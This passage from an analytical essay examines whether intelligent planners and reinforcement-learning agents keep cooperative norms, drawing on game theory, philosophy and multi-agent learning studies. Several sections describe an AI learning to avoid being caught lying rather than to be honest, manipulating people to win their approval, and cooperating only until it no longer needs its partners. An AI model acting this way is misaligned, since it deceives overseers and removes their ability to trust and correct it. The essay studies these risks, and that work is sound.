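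Byrnes thinks humans want approval for its own sake because they plan poorly. He compares this desire to pain. People who cannot feel pain, for example because of leprosy, are often careless about injuries even when they know the consequences. Similarly, someone who merely knew that allies are useful would often forget to win them over or not bother. Wanting approval for its own sake prevents such lapses, and Byrnes believes this outweighs the disadvantage of sometimes seeking approval when it brings no benefit. In Bear and Rand's model, likewise, agents for whom deliberation takes little effort have little use for a cooperative habit.

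In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes views the brain as a reinforcement-learning system with innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. One of these, which he calls "Approval Reward", makes people feel good when they think someone they like or admire approves of them, and bad when they think that person disapproves. Imagined reactions can trigger it too, so a person can feel proud of an honest act that nobody saw. Byrnes suggests that this drive is why most people follow norms in private and punish those who break them. He hypothesizes that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce it, but neuroscientists have not identified them.

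Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to lack such a drive unless their designers find a way to build it in. According to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. An agent of this kind turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", partly because a trainer can penalise only the lies they detect.

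Byrnes makes an exception for language models that get their abilities mainly from imitating people, because most people are not ruthless. But he thinks imitation cannot take a system far beyond what humans already know, so developers will turn to methods that rely on planning. A reader objected in the comments that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning, and that a system that imitated people well enough could also imitate how they invent things while keeping their social instincts. Byrnes replied that a system making discoveries over a long period must keep selecting which new ideas to retain, and that this selection would gradually outweigh the imitation. An argument about ideal planners cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how future systems will work.

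Even an agent that wanted approval for its own sake might not keep the norm. Byrnes worries that a very powerful AI that wanted admiration might manipulate people into admiring it. An agent that wanted to *be* honest would not have this reason to manipulate people, because changing what they think of it would not make it honest. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith similarly distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it.

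Byrnes finds both motives in himself. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, even if the other person would not care much. Yet he hardly minds disagreeing openly with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that his pride in being honest matters more to him than the risk of disapproval. He currently thinks such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but do not arise automatically.

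He also suspects that an agent rewarded by other people's approval will learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. If so, "do what the community approves of" is a poor way to acquire the motives that would make an agent reliable when nobody is watching.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent agent to see why cooperation is good and want it. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday.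 The man may be irrational in this respect, but he could still be an excellent planner.

The thesis fits another of Hume's views, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about morality and remain unmoved. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

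The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a capable agent could have, not how common selfish or harmful goals will be among the agents that evolution or engineers produce. It removes one reason to assume that a capable planner will keep norms, but it does not show that the planner will break them.

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. A good reputation can be another when people control what the agent needs. But he warns against relying on such motives to keep an agent cooperative. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might help people because they maintained its computers, but would turn on them as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

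The same paper contains a possible reply to the knave. If partners avoid agents they cannot trust, an agent may do best to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Acting as though it had this goal would not be enough, because others respond to what it wants as well as to what it does.

### When others can read an agent's intentions

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever is best for itself at the time. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by defecting. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. He argued that it can then be rational to become a constrained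 maximiser, and therefore to act like one.

Suppose that a share x of the population is constrained. A constrained agent recognises another with probability y, and mistakes a straightforward maximiser for one with probability z. They play the donation game once, with b = 3 and c = 1. Two constrained agents earn 2y each on average. A constrained agent that meets a maximiser loses z on average, and the maximiser gains 3z. Being constrained is therefore better if:

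2xy − (1 − x)z > 3xz, which simplifies to y/z > 1 + 1/(2x).

Constrained agents must be more than twice as likely to trust each other as to trust a maximiser if they make up half the population, and more than six times as likely if they make up only a tenth.

*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested how well people predict whether others will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three before playing a prisoner's dilemma, then predicted what the others would do. They correctly predicted 130 of 146 decisions to cooperate, but also expected cooperation in 31 of the 52 cases where the other person defected. That gives y = 0.89 and z = 0.60, a ratio of about 1.5. With 74% of decisions cooperative, the formula requires about 1.7. Participants could read each other to some extent, but not well enough for constraint to be worthwhile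 at these payoffs. At b = 5, the required ratio would be 1.34, and constraint would have been worthwhile. This is only a rough test, since the people who cooperated may not have been constrained maximisers.

A capable planner might be harder to read than a person. If it can imitate a constrained agent perfectly, z equals y and the condition fails for every x. Gauthier's reply therefore works only if others can see through pretence, and greater intelligence may do more to help an agent pretend than to help others detect the pretence.

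Parfit also questioned the move from a rational disposition to a rational act, arguing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. For example, someone facing a robber might take a drug that makes them immune to threats, but what they then did could still be irrational. Whether or not such acts count as rational, the practical question is whether the agent will carry them out once its partner has cooperated. A planner that could drop its constraint at that point would gain by doing so, and partners who could read it well would expect this. But by Bostrom's argument, an agent that really has promise-keeping as a final goal has a reason to prevent later changes to that goal.

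Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's idea with computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). His players could inspect each other's programs before deciding whether to cooperate, so no player could hide its disposition. Conditional cooperators, which cooperated with players that would cooperate with them, did well. But Danielson found that a "reciprocal cooperator" could do better. It treated conditional cooperators and defectors as a conditional cooperator would, but exploited players that cooperated unconditionally. In the running example, it would earn 3 against each unconditional cooperator, instead of the 2 a conditional cooperator would earn.

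Reading intentions can therefore favour an agent that cooperates only with those who would withhold something from it if it didn't. Such an agent keeps its agreements with its equals and exploits anyone who will help it whether or not it cooperates.

Programs that inspect each other may also run forever if each simulates the other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues solved this problem by having each program search for a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem in logic guarantees that two such programs will find these proofs and cooperate. Their "PrudentBot" also defects against players that always cooperate. But these programs are short and each has the other's complete code, whereas the intentions of a person or a large neural network are much harder to establish.

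### Cooperating without looking

People may be able to judge how someone reached a decision even when they cannot read that person's deeper intentions. A friend who works out what a favour will involve before agreeing may seem less reliable than one who agrees at once. In *Cooperate without Looking* (2015), Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak used a repeated game to explain why.

In each round, an agent receives an envelope that shows the size of its temptation to defect, which is usually small but occasionally large. The agent can look inside before deciding whether to cooperate. The partner sees whether the agent looked and what it did, and then decides whether to continue the relationship.

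Suppose the agent earns 2 each round by cooperating, and another round has a 90% chance of following if the partner stays. A lasting relationship is then worth 20 to the agent. Nine times in ten, it could get 3 by defecting, and one time in ten it could get 50. The partner gains 2 when the agent cooperates and loses 30 when it defects.

An agent that always looked at the temptation would cooperate when it was 3 and defect when it was 50. The partner would then average 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2 per round, so it would do better to leave. If the partner leaves as soon as the agent looks, looking and then defecting earns the agent only 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7 on average, while cooperating without looking earns 20. Cooperating without looking, with a partner who leaves if the agent looks, is an equilibrium when the relationship is worth more to the agent than the average temptation. Not looking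 matters when the relationship is also worth less than the largest temptation.

This is an exception to Byrnes's claim about ideal planners, since the agent does worse if it finds out when defection would benefit it. But the exception holds only if the partner can see whether the agent has looked. If the agent can check the envelope in secret, it can cooperate in the ordinary rounds and take the 50 when the chance comes. An agent that calculates quickly and privately can check in secret.

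Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested the idea on people in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016). Participants decided whether to pay to help someone else. In one experiment, they could check the price before deciding, and in another, the researchers measured how long they took. A different participant then decided how much money to entrust to them. People who helped without checking, or helped quickly, were trusted with more money and also returned more of it, so the way they decided was an accurate sign of their trustworthiness.

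But participants also checked less often and decided faster when they knew the other person would see how they decided. Some cooperated without checking because they wanted to impress an audience, and they calculated more in private. A planner might do the same. If the trust is valuable enough, however, it might let others monitor its reasoning, which would give it a reason not to look for profitable exceptions.

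### Whether reason alone commits an agent to morality

All of these replies depend on how others respond. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without them in *Reason and Morality* (1978), by arguing that an agent contradicts itself if it denies other agents' rights. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes to use Gewirth's argument to restrain artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as autonomous and rational as humans. In outline, the agent has to accept that:

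1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good, in the sense that I want to achieve it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so all other such agents have it too.

Kornai thinks an error-free proof of this would override the orthogonality thesis for any AI able to understand it. He compares it to a theorem about finite groups, which constrains even a superintelligence because nobody can build a group that violates it. He hopes the proof would rule out the worst harms, though it would not teach the AI everything that people value.

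No such proof exists yet. Gewirth's full argument is 380 pages long and written in ordinary philosophical prose, and Kornai notes that formally checking a 255-page mathematical proof took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years.

The step from 4 to 5 is also doubtful. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that agents can want others not to interfere with them without claiming that others *ought* not to. A planner could therefore say "I need my freedom and will defend it" without claiming a right that it would have to extend to others, and so without contradicting itself.

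Even if the argument succeeds, an agent can violate a right that it has reason to respect, whereas nobody can build a mathematically impossible group. Kornai acknowledges that people live with contradictions all the time, and that an AI might deceive itself or refuse to count humans as agents. As a remedy, he suggests another theorem, which he describes as speculative, that agents which accept Gewirth's conclusion reason more powerfully than those which do not, and so would prosper and restrain the rest. Without that theorem, the proof would apply only to agents that already care about being consistent.

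Gewirth's conclusion would also sometimes require an agent to ignore its community. If every agent has a right to freedom and well-being, a serf has that right even where everyone approves of serfdom. The argument therefore supports some cooperative norms better than it supports the rule of doing what the community approves of.

### When others have nothing to withhold

A planner that nobody can read, and that has no moral commitments of its own, may still need other people. Suppose that it can get by itself whatever its partner would have provided, at a price k. The partner's help is then worth at most k to the planner, even though the planner's help is still worth 3 to the partner. The condition for cooperation in the repeated game, δ > c/b, then becomes:

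δ > 1/k.

| Value of the partner's help to the planner | Chance of another round must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 or less | no chance is high enough |

At k = 1, mutual cooperation would still leave the partner with 2 per round, but the planner would gain nothing from it. The same happens with reputation, where the condition is qk > 1. Even if everyone knows what the planner has done, a bad reputation does not matter to it once it can replace their help easily enough.

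Active penalties can also stop deterring a planner that learns to protect itself. If each of ten neighbours' penalties falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the total penalty for breaking a norm falls from 2 to 0.5, and the planner will break the norm to save 1. The community's approval may be as easy to read as before, but it no longer predicts anything the planner cares about.

Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied their unpaid tickets in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007). Diplomats from some countries, including Norway and Sweden, had none, while Kuwait's had almost 250 each per year. Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more unpaid tickets. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates, unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. Some diplomats had obeyed the rules without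 enforcement, apparently because of norms they had brought from home, but most violations stopped only when the city could penalize them.

The diplomats still depended on other people for almost everything else. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an optimist citing Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly humble. But Lee also needed ministers, voters and investors, so his example is weak evidence of how an agent that needs nobody would behave.

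A planner that expects to become independent of its partners has a reason to behave well until then, so they cannot tell from its good record alone whether it will continue to cooperate. If they know exactly when it will stop needing them, they face a game with a known last round, and cooperation between selfish players may unravel from the end. If they do not know, they may go on helping it to become independent.

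Communities can sometimes keep a powerful agent dependent on them. Even if each member is easy to replace, replacing all of them at once may be hard, so a joint threat to withhold help could still restrain the agent. But each member might gain by dealing with the agent separately, and a powerful agent can offer good terms.

### The norms of unseen powers

Even an agent more powerful than everyone around it cannot be certain that nothing more powerful exists. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a superintelligence might think it was living in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and might change its behaviour as a result. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) extends this idea to the "cosmic host", his term for whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale, which might include advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation, or gods. These beings may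 have their own norms, based on their preferences or agreements. Bostrom argues that humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to create a superintelligence that respects such norms. He compares insisting on purely human norms to the arrogance of a person who ignores society's rules.

The planner would again depend on others if it believed some unseen power might punish it for breaking a norm. Suppose breaking the norm gains it 1 unit, and it believes the chance of punishment is 1%. It should keep the norm if the punishment would be a loss of more than 100 units.

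But the planner also has to consider powers that would punish it for *keeping* the norm. If h is the probability of punishment for breaking it, h′ the probability of punishment for keeping it, and L the loss in either case, it should keep the norm only if:

(h − h′) × L > 1.

If the planner knows nothing about what these powers want, it has no reason to think that h is greater than h′, and the size of the punishment makes no difference. Under radical uncertainty, the planner may be unable to estimate either probability or list the powers it should consider. An agent that follows its neighbours' approval can at least observe how they react.

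One could try to work out what unseen powers would approve of. Strong beings may worry about still stronger ones, and so have an interest in a general norm that the strong should spare the weak. If an evidential reasoner thinks a stronger power will probably reason as it does, it could also treat its own choice to spare weaker beings as evidence that the stronger power will spare it. In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom raised the related possibility that such an agent might become altruistic towards others like itself in the universe, or act as though it had.

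This gives the norm some content, but the reasoning is contested. It also requires the stronger power to see the planner's treatment of humans as similar to its own treatment of the planner. The strongest powers might instead have agreed to respect one another and do as they like with everyone else, as Dal Bó's king might agree with other kings.

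## What reinforcement-learning agents do without being told to cooperate

A reinforcement-learning agent usually begins by acting at random. After each act it receives a numerical reward, and over many trials it does more of whatever has brought higher rewards. It hasn't been raised by people or trained on their writing, so any norm it ends up following came from the rewards, the other agents or something its designers built in. Such agents therefore give the cleanest test of whether cooperation emerges by itself, as long as we separate what the designers supplied from what the agents learned.

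### Why independent learners usually defect

Most early experiments used independent learners, which respond only to their own rewards and treat other agents as part of their surroundings. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the agent expects from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, the agent updates its estimate:

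Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)].

β sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives future rewards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally tries one at random.

Suppose two such learners play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and neither remembers the previous round. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so both learn to defect. They average 1 a round at the start, when they choose at random, but as each pursues higher rewards, their average falls to nearly 0.

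Agents with memory could reciprocate, but they would have trouble learning to. An agent can learn that cooperation brings cooperation only from a partner that responds to what it does, and a partner still acting at random does not. By the time either could learn to reciprocate, both are usually defecting, and random trials seldom change that. If each agent picks an action at random in one round out of ten and otherwise defects, each cooperates in 5% of rounds, and both cooperate in the same round only once in 400. When only one cooperates, it loses 1 and gets nothing back.

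Independent learners can also become aggressive without being directly rewarded for aggression. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues had two agents collect apples in a simple video game. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

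### When agents do not know how far their interests align

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could not tell whether they were in a social dilemma. Each agent in a pair had four coins and either put them all in a common pot or kept them. The experimenters multiplied the pot by a number that varied from one pairing to the next, then split it equally. A contributor gets back half of its multiplied coins, so a selfish agent does better by contributing only when the multiplier is above 2. Between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma, and below 1, contributing makes the pair poorer.

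The agents used small neural networks instead of a lookup table. In some experiments they saw the true multiplier, and in others a random error was added to it. The error's standard deviation was 2, which is large given that the multiplier ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. Orzan and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was a public reputation, which followed stern judging whenever the true multiplier was at least 1. The other was an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates itself and adds to what it earns in the game. Here it was the payoff the agent would get from playing against itself. The table shows the percentage of choices at the end of training that were contributions.

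| | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True multiplier visible | 0 | 2 | 78 | 98 |
| Noisy multiplier | 9 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Noisy, with reputation | 22 | 25 | 33 | 65 |
| Noisy, with intrinsic reward | 31 | 36 | 45 | 78 |
| Noisy, with both | 30 | 37 | 49 | 83 |

Uncertainty greatly reduced cooperation, even at a multiplier of 3.5, where contributing is best for a selfish agent. The fall in cooperation at a multiplier of 1.5 is harder to interpret, because selfish agents should keep their coins in that game, and agents that used a simple Q-table did. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural-network agents may have carried over a habit of contributing from games with higher multipliers. If so, uncertainty partly removed a mistake that benefited both players.

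Noise explains only part of the fall. During training, all multipliers from 0.5 to 3.5 were equally likely. A selfish agent that made the best use of what it saw would contribute whenever the noisy value was above 2. That agent would contribute about 77% of the time at a true multiplier of 3.5, and 40% at 1.5. The learners contributed 40% and 16% of the time, so they also failed to learn the best response to the information they had.

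In the evolutionary simulations by van den Berg and Wenseleers, uncertainty about payoffs raised cooperation, because agents played as if every game were the average one and could reward a cooperative partner in it. This is compatible with the result from Orzan and colleagues, whose experiments used an average multiplier of 2, at which a selfish agent earns the same by contributing or keeping. Without reputations, their agents saw only the multiplier and could not respond to what a partner had done. The effect of uncertainty on cooperation therefore depends on the average game and on whether agents can reciprocate in it.

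The intrinsic reward was the more effective remedy, but it works by changing what the agent wants. Suppose an agent in the donation game gives a weight w to the imagined game against itself and 1 − w to the real one. Cooperating then brings it (1 − w)(bp − c) + w(b − c), and defecting brings (1 − w)bp, where p is the chance that the real partner cooperates. Cooperating is better if:

w × b > c, or w > c/b.

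In the running example, an agent that gives more than a third of the weight to the imagined game will cooperate with anyone, including a constant defector. An evidential reasoner will also cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner will do exactly as it does is more than a third. But the evidential reasoner gets there by reasoning about its partner, whereas the designers of these learners wrote cooperation into the reward, so the learners are poor evidence that cooperation emerges unaided.

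The remedies also led agents to contribute where they should not have. At a multiplier of 0.5, agents with the intrinsic reward contributed 31% of the time, although every contribution reduced the pair's total. Orzan and colleagues also tried adding "steering agents", which do not learn and follow the norm as far as their noisy observations allow. When 90% of agents were steering agents and reputation was the only other remedy, agents contributed 98% of the time at a multiplier of 1.5, but also 45% of the time at a multiplier of 0.5. These averages include the steering agents' own choices.

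### Learning under a fixed assessment rule

The reputation mechanism and the steering agents came from an earlier study by Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. It tested whether learners would use a good assessment rule if given one. Ten Q-learners met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, 200 times in each of 10,000 episodes. A central observer applied the stern judging rule to every act and made almost no mistakes. The agents only had to learn how to treat partners with each reputation.

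The reinforcement-learning agents mostly learned to defect. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, they cooperated barely more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful agents, predict 70% to 75% cooperation for a population of this size under the same rule when the benefit is five times the cost.

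Stern judging makes cooperation stable once it is common, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody looks at reputations. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice only if the others hunt it too. Agents that start out acting at random have no reason to expect others to cooperate.

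Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some learners with fixed reciprocators, which cooperated with partners in good standing and defected against the rest. When reciprocators made up 20% of the population, the remaining agents reliably learned to cooperate, and to do so conditionally, because under stern judging an agent that helps everyone damages its own reputation. The reciprocators did not have this effect under the rule that gave everyone a bad reputation.

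The 20% agrees well with the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which a good reputation that everyone knows is worth earning if the share of partners who act on it is above c/b, or one fifth when b is five times c. In a population of ten with two fixed reciprocators, a learner meets one of them in two rounds out of nine, just above the threshold. With only one reciprocator, the rate would be one in nine, well below it. Seeding at the 20% level therefore makes cooperation the better choice even if every other learner defects, so the learners discover an incentive that the designers created.

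Rewarding agents for how they would do against themselves raised cooperation to about 75% without seeding the population with fixed reciprocators, but it did not make the agents agree on what the labels meant. Some cooperated with partners labelled good and defected against those labelled bad, while others learned the reverse. Either convention works if everybody shares it, but when agents follow different ones, some refuse to cooperate by mistake. With a suitable intrinsic reward, making only 5% of the population fixed reciprocators was enough to get the agents to agree on one convention, and cooperation rose to at least 90%.

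A population can also learn to cooperate while leaving some members out. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Agents could see whether a partner belonged to their own group, and the assessment rule could judge acts within and between groups differently. The benefit of cooperating was ten times its cost. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the ratio of the worse-off group's average payoff to the better-off group's.

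When stern judging applied to everyone, the agents learned cooperative and fair policies. When the designers used stern judging within groups but image scoring between them, some populations still did well, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation. This unfairness arose because the agents adapted to a rule that treated meetings within and between groups differently, although nobody had told them to favour a group.

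These Q-learners cooperated without seeding, unlike those of Anastassacos and colleagues. One possible reason is that an agent that received help credited it to its own last action in the same kind of situation. This gave the agent a direct but crude link between its actions and how others treated it.

More recent work suggests that such details matter a great deal. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results from a doctoral project with 500 Q-learners. A central system broadcast everyone's reputation, and each agent saw its own and its partner's. The experiment did not alter the agents' rewards. The population learned to cooperate selectively under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into defection under image scoring, shunning and a rule that assigned everyone a bad reputation. Evolutionary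 theory divides the rules in much the same way.

At first, agents that used reputations competed with agents that simply defected. Once enough agents had begun to discriminate by reputation, the whole population moved quickly to cooperation. Fewer such agents were needed under stern judging than under simple standing. Chiva Gil found that whether the population reached this point before defectors took over depended largely on the learning algorithm. Random variation in the updates helped, as did learning rates that depended on how often an agent had met a given situation. Seeing one's own reputation plausibly helps too, because an agent that sees only its partner's has more difficulty connecting the help it receives with its own earlier actions.

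Chiva Gil concludes that reputation can be much more effective among learners than earlier work had reported. The earlier failures do not show that selfish learners can never use a good rule. But two agents with the same aims, information and rule may end up cooperating or defecting depending on how they update their estimates, so rationality alone does not determine which a real agent will do.

### When agents assign the reputations

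In all these experiments, someone outside the population chose the rule and applied it. Xu, García and Handfield (2019), in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, let agents choose how to judge as well as how to act. Their agents learned by imitating others who were doing better and occasionally trying something new, rather than by reinforcement. Each agent had one of four ways of treating partners and one of 16 assessment rules for reporting on them. Reporting took no effort, and reports became public.

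Cooperation collapsed to 7% of the level achieved under the best imposed rule in small populations, and to about 3% in populations above 50. More than 80% of the agents defected in the long run, even though some combinations of acting and judging could repel defectors directly.

The reason is that an agent's way of judging others hardly affects its own payoff. Suppose everyone is a reciprocator and uses stern judging. An agent that adopts a worse rule earns the same as before, so nothing stops the worse rule from spreading by chance. Once it is common, reputations no longer distinguish defectors from cooperators, and defectors take over. Xu and colleagues describe a reputation system as a public good, which careless judges degrade without suffering for it. This is a second-order free-rider problem, even when enforcement takes no effort.

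Restricting agents to two rules, stern judging and simple standing, raised cooperation to 85% of the best level. Adding shunning as a third option reduced this to 46%, and adding image scoring instead reduced it to 36%. Each of these rules can keep out defectors if everyone uses it, so cooperation fell because agents judged each other by different rules.

Anastassacos and colleagues found the same weakness in Q-learners. In their decentralised experiments, a randomly chosen third agent judged each meeting without being rewarded for it. The learners quickly became constant defectors, which made reputations meaningless, so the agents had nothing from which to learn how to judge. Even when half the population consisted of fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Keeping the reciprocators and adding the intrinsic reward raised cooperation to 80%.

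In those successful runs, the agents settled on image scoring about three quarters of the time, although theorists regard it as fragile. Image scoring judges an act by itself, which takes less coordination than also considering the recipient's reputation, and this may be why the learners found it first. But the designers had supplied most of what made cooperation possible by holding half of the population fixed and altering the rewards.

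These results bear on the claim that community approval is a reliable guide that is easy to use. Approval may be easy for an agent to read, but someone still has to produce approval that carries information, and selfish learners have no reason to learn how.

### Learning to choose the norm

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a 2026 work in progress, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos trained one dedicated agent to choose the assessment rule for a population of 100. The members used three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with those in good standing. They changed strategy mainly by imitating more successful members. At each step, the norm-setting agent saw a sample of interactions, chose one of 16 rules, and received a reward equal to the population's rate of cooperation.

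The designers made other agents' cooperation this agent's only goal, so it is not selfish in the usual sense. Its task was hard because at most one member changed strategy at each step, so a good choice of rule brought little immediate reward. Populations also tended to get stuck near universal defection, where the agent kept seeing the same thing and could forget what it had learned elsewhere. Training on several populations in parallel reduced this problem.

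When the agent saw only one interaction at a time, the population cooperated about as much as it did under rules picked at random. When the agent saw up to 1,000 interactions, it could guide populations to cooperation from a much wider range of starting points, and it chose more of the rules that theorists recommend. But it still did worse than imposing stern judging throughout, even though it could have chosen stern judging at every step.

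Here a simple rule outperformed an attempt to respond to each situation. The norm-setter's flexibility would have helped only if it had assessed the population well enough. But a community in an unfamiliar environment may not have a proven rule, and Pires and colleagues drew on two decades of theory to choose theirs.

### Learning from approval itself

The agents discussed so far receive a reputation as a label and must work out its value. Other studies use agents that learn from acts of approval and disapproval. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed agents in a world with several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents struggled to connect it with the berry.

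The designers made some berries taboo. An agent that ate one got a mark that others could see. Agents earned a reward for punishing marked agents and a penalty for punishing unmarked ones. They learned to avoid poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo, because punishment came sooner than the poison's effects, and they did so without understanding that the taboo protected them. This supports the point that approval and disapproval can teach faster than experience.

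Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The group's overall rewards rose, even though agents gave up good food and spent time punishing each other for eating it. With more violations to punish, agents got more practice at recognising and punishing violators. As they became better enforcers, others learned to comply with both taboos, including the useful one.

So an arbitrary rule can help indirectly, at least while a group is still learning to enforce rules. But the taboo on the harmless berry could help only because the other taboo was worth enforcing. The designers had decided what was taboo, made violations visible and rewarded punishment, so agents had no reason to leave punishing to others. The agents learned how to enforce and comply with rules, and they would presumably have learned to enforce a taboo on a nutritious berry just as readily.

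Eugene Vinitsky, Raphael Köster and colleagues did not specify what the norm should be in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023). Each agent could see all the punishments in the group and used them to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given act. The designers also gave each agent an internal reward for punishing acts that its classifier predicted others would disapprove of.

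Norms emerged in groups of these agents, partly because each punishment makes similar punishments more likely. Suppose that agents are replanting bushes with red or green berries, and that by chance six of the first ten punishments fall on those who plant red. Each agent's classifier now leans slightly towards disapproval of planting red, so agents punish it more, which gives every classifier stronger evidence that planting red is disapproved of. The initial chance imbalance can grow in this way into a firm norm. This is valuable when a group would gain from almost any shared choice, as when bushes ripen faster if everyone plants the same colour.

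The classifier does not favour norms that help the group over norms that harm it, and Vinitsky and colleagues investigated when the norms were beneficial. Their agents come closest to following the rule "do what the community approves of", but the designers built in the interest in community approval, and the agents learned what the community approved of.

Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan replaced trial and error with inference in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Their agents start without knowing the community's rules, but assume that it has some and that most members follow them while pursuing their own ends. Each agent watches what others do and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each candidate rule.

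Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that a village forbids picking fruit from a certain tree. If the rule exists, 95% of people who pass the tree will leave the fruit alone, and if it does not, half of them will. Each person who walks past without picking multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. After four such people, the newcomer thinks the rule is more likely than not, and after eight it is about 95% sure. It has learned the rule without breaking it or seeing anyone punished. If the ninth person picks some fruit, the newcomer's confidence falls to about 65%.

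Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that newcomers could learn an existing population's norms quickly in this way. Groups whose members started with different beliefs about the norms also converged, because each member took the others' behaviour as evidence. The agents learned and sustained rules for managing shared resources and for compensating those whose work benefited everyone.

Convergence here depends on the agents assuming that shared rules exist. If everyone in a group mistakenly believes in a useless rule, they will all obey it and take one another's obedience as confirmation, much as people do in an informational cascade. The agents also need a list of candidate rules that includes the real ones. An agent under radical uncertainty may not have such a list, just as a rational learner may lack a "grain of truth", meaning a prior that gives some probability to its opponents' actual strategies.

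### Varied partners in place of built-in cooperation

Other researchers tried to produce cooperation without reputations or sanctions by giving agents information about how their partners learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster, Richard Chen and colleagues built agents that calculated how their own behaviour would change a partner's next learning step. Two such agents could learn to reciprocate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the designers had to tell each agent how its partner learned. The method also assumed that the partner was not making the same calculation, which was false when two such agents played each other.

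Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that varied training partners could replace this machinery. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent was a small neural network with a memory of the whole game so far. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player, and was not told which kind of partner it had. The fixed player chose its moves using five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

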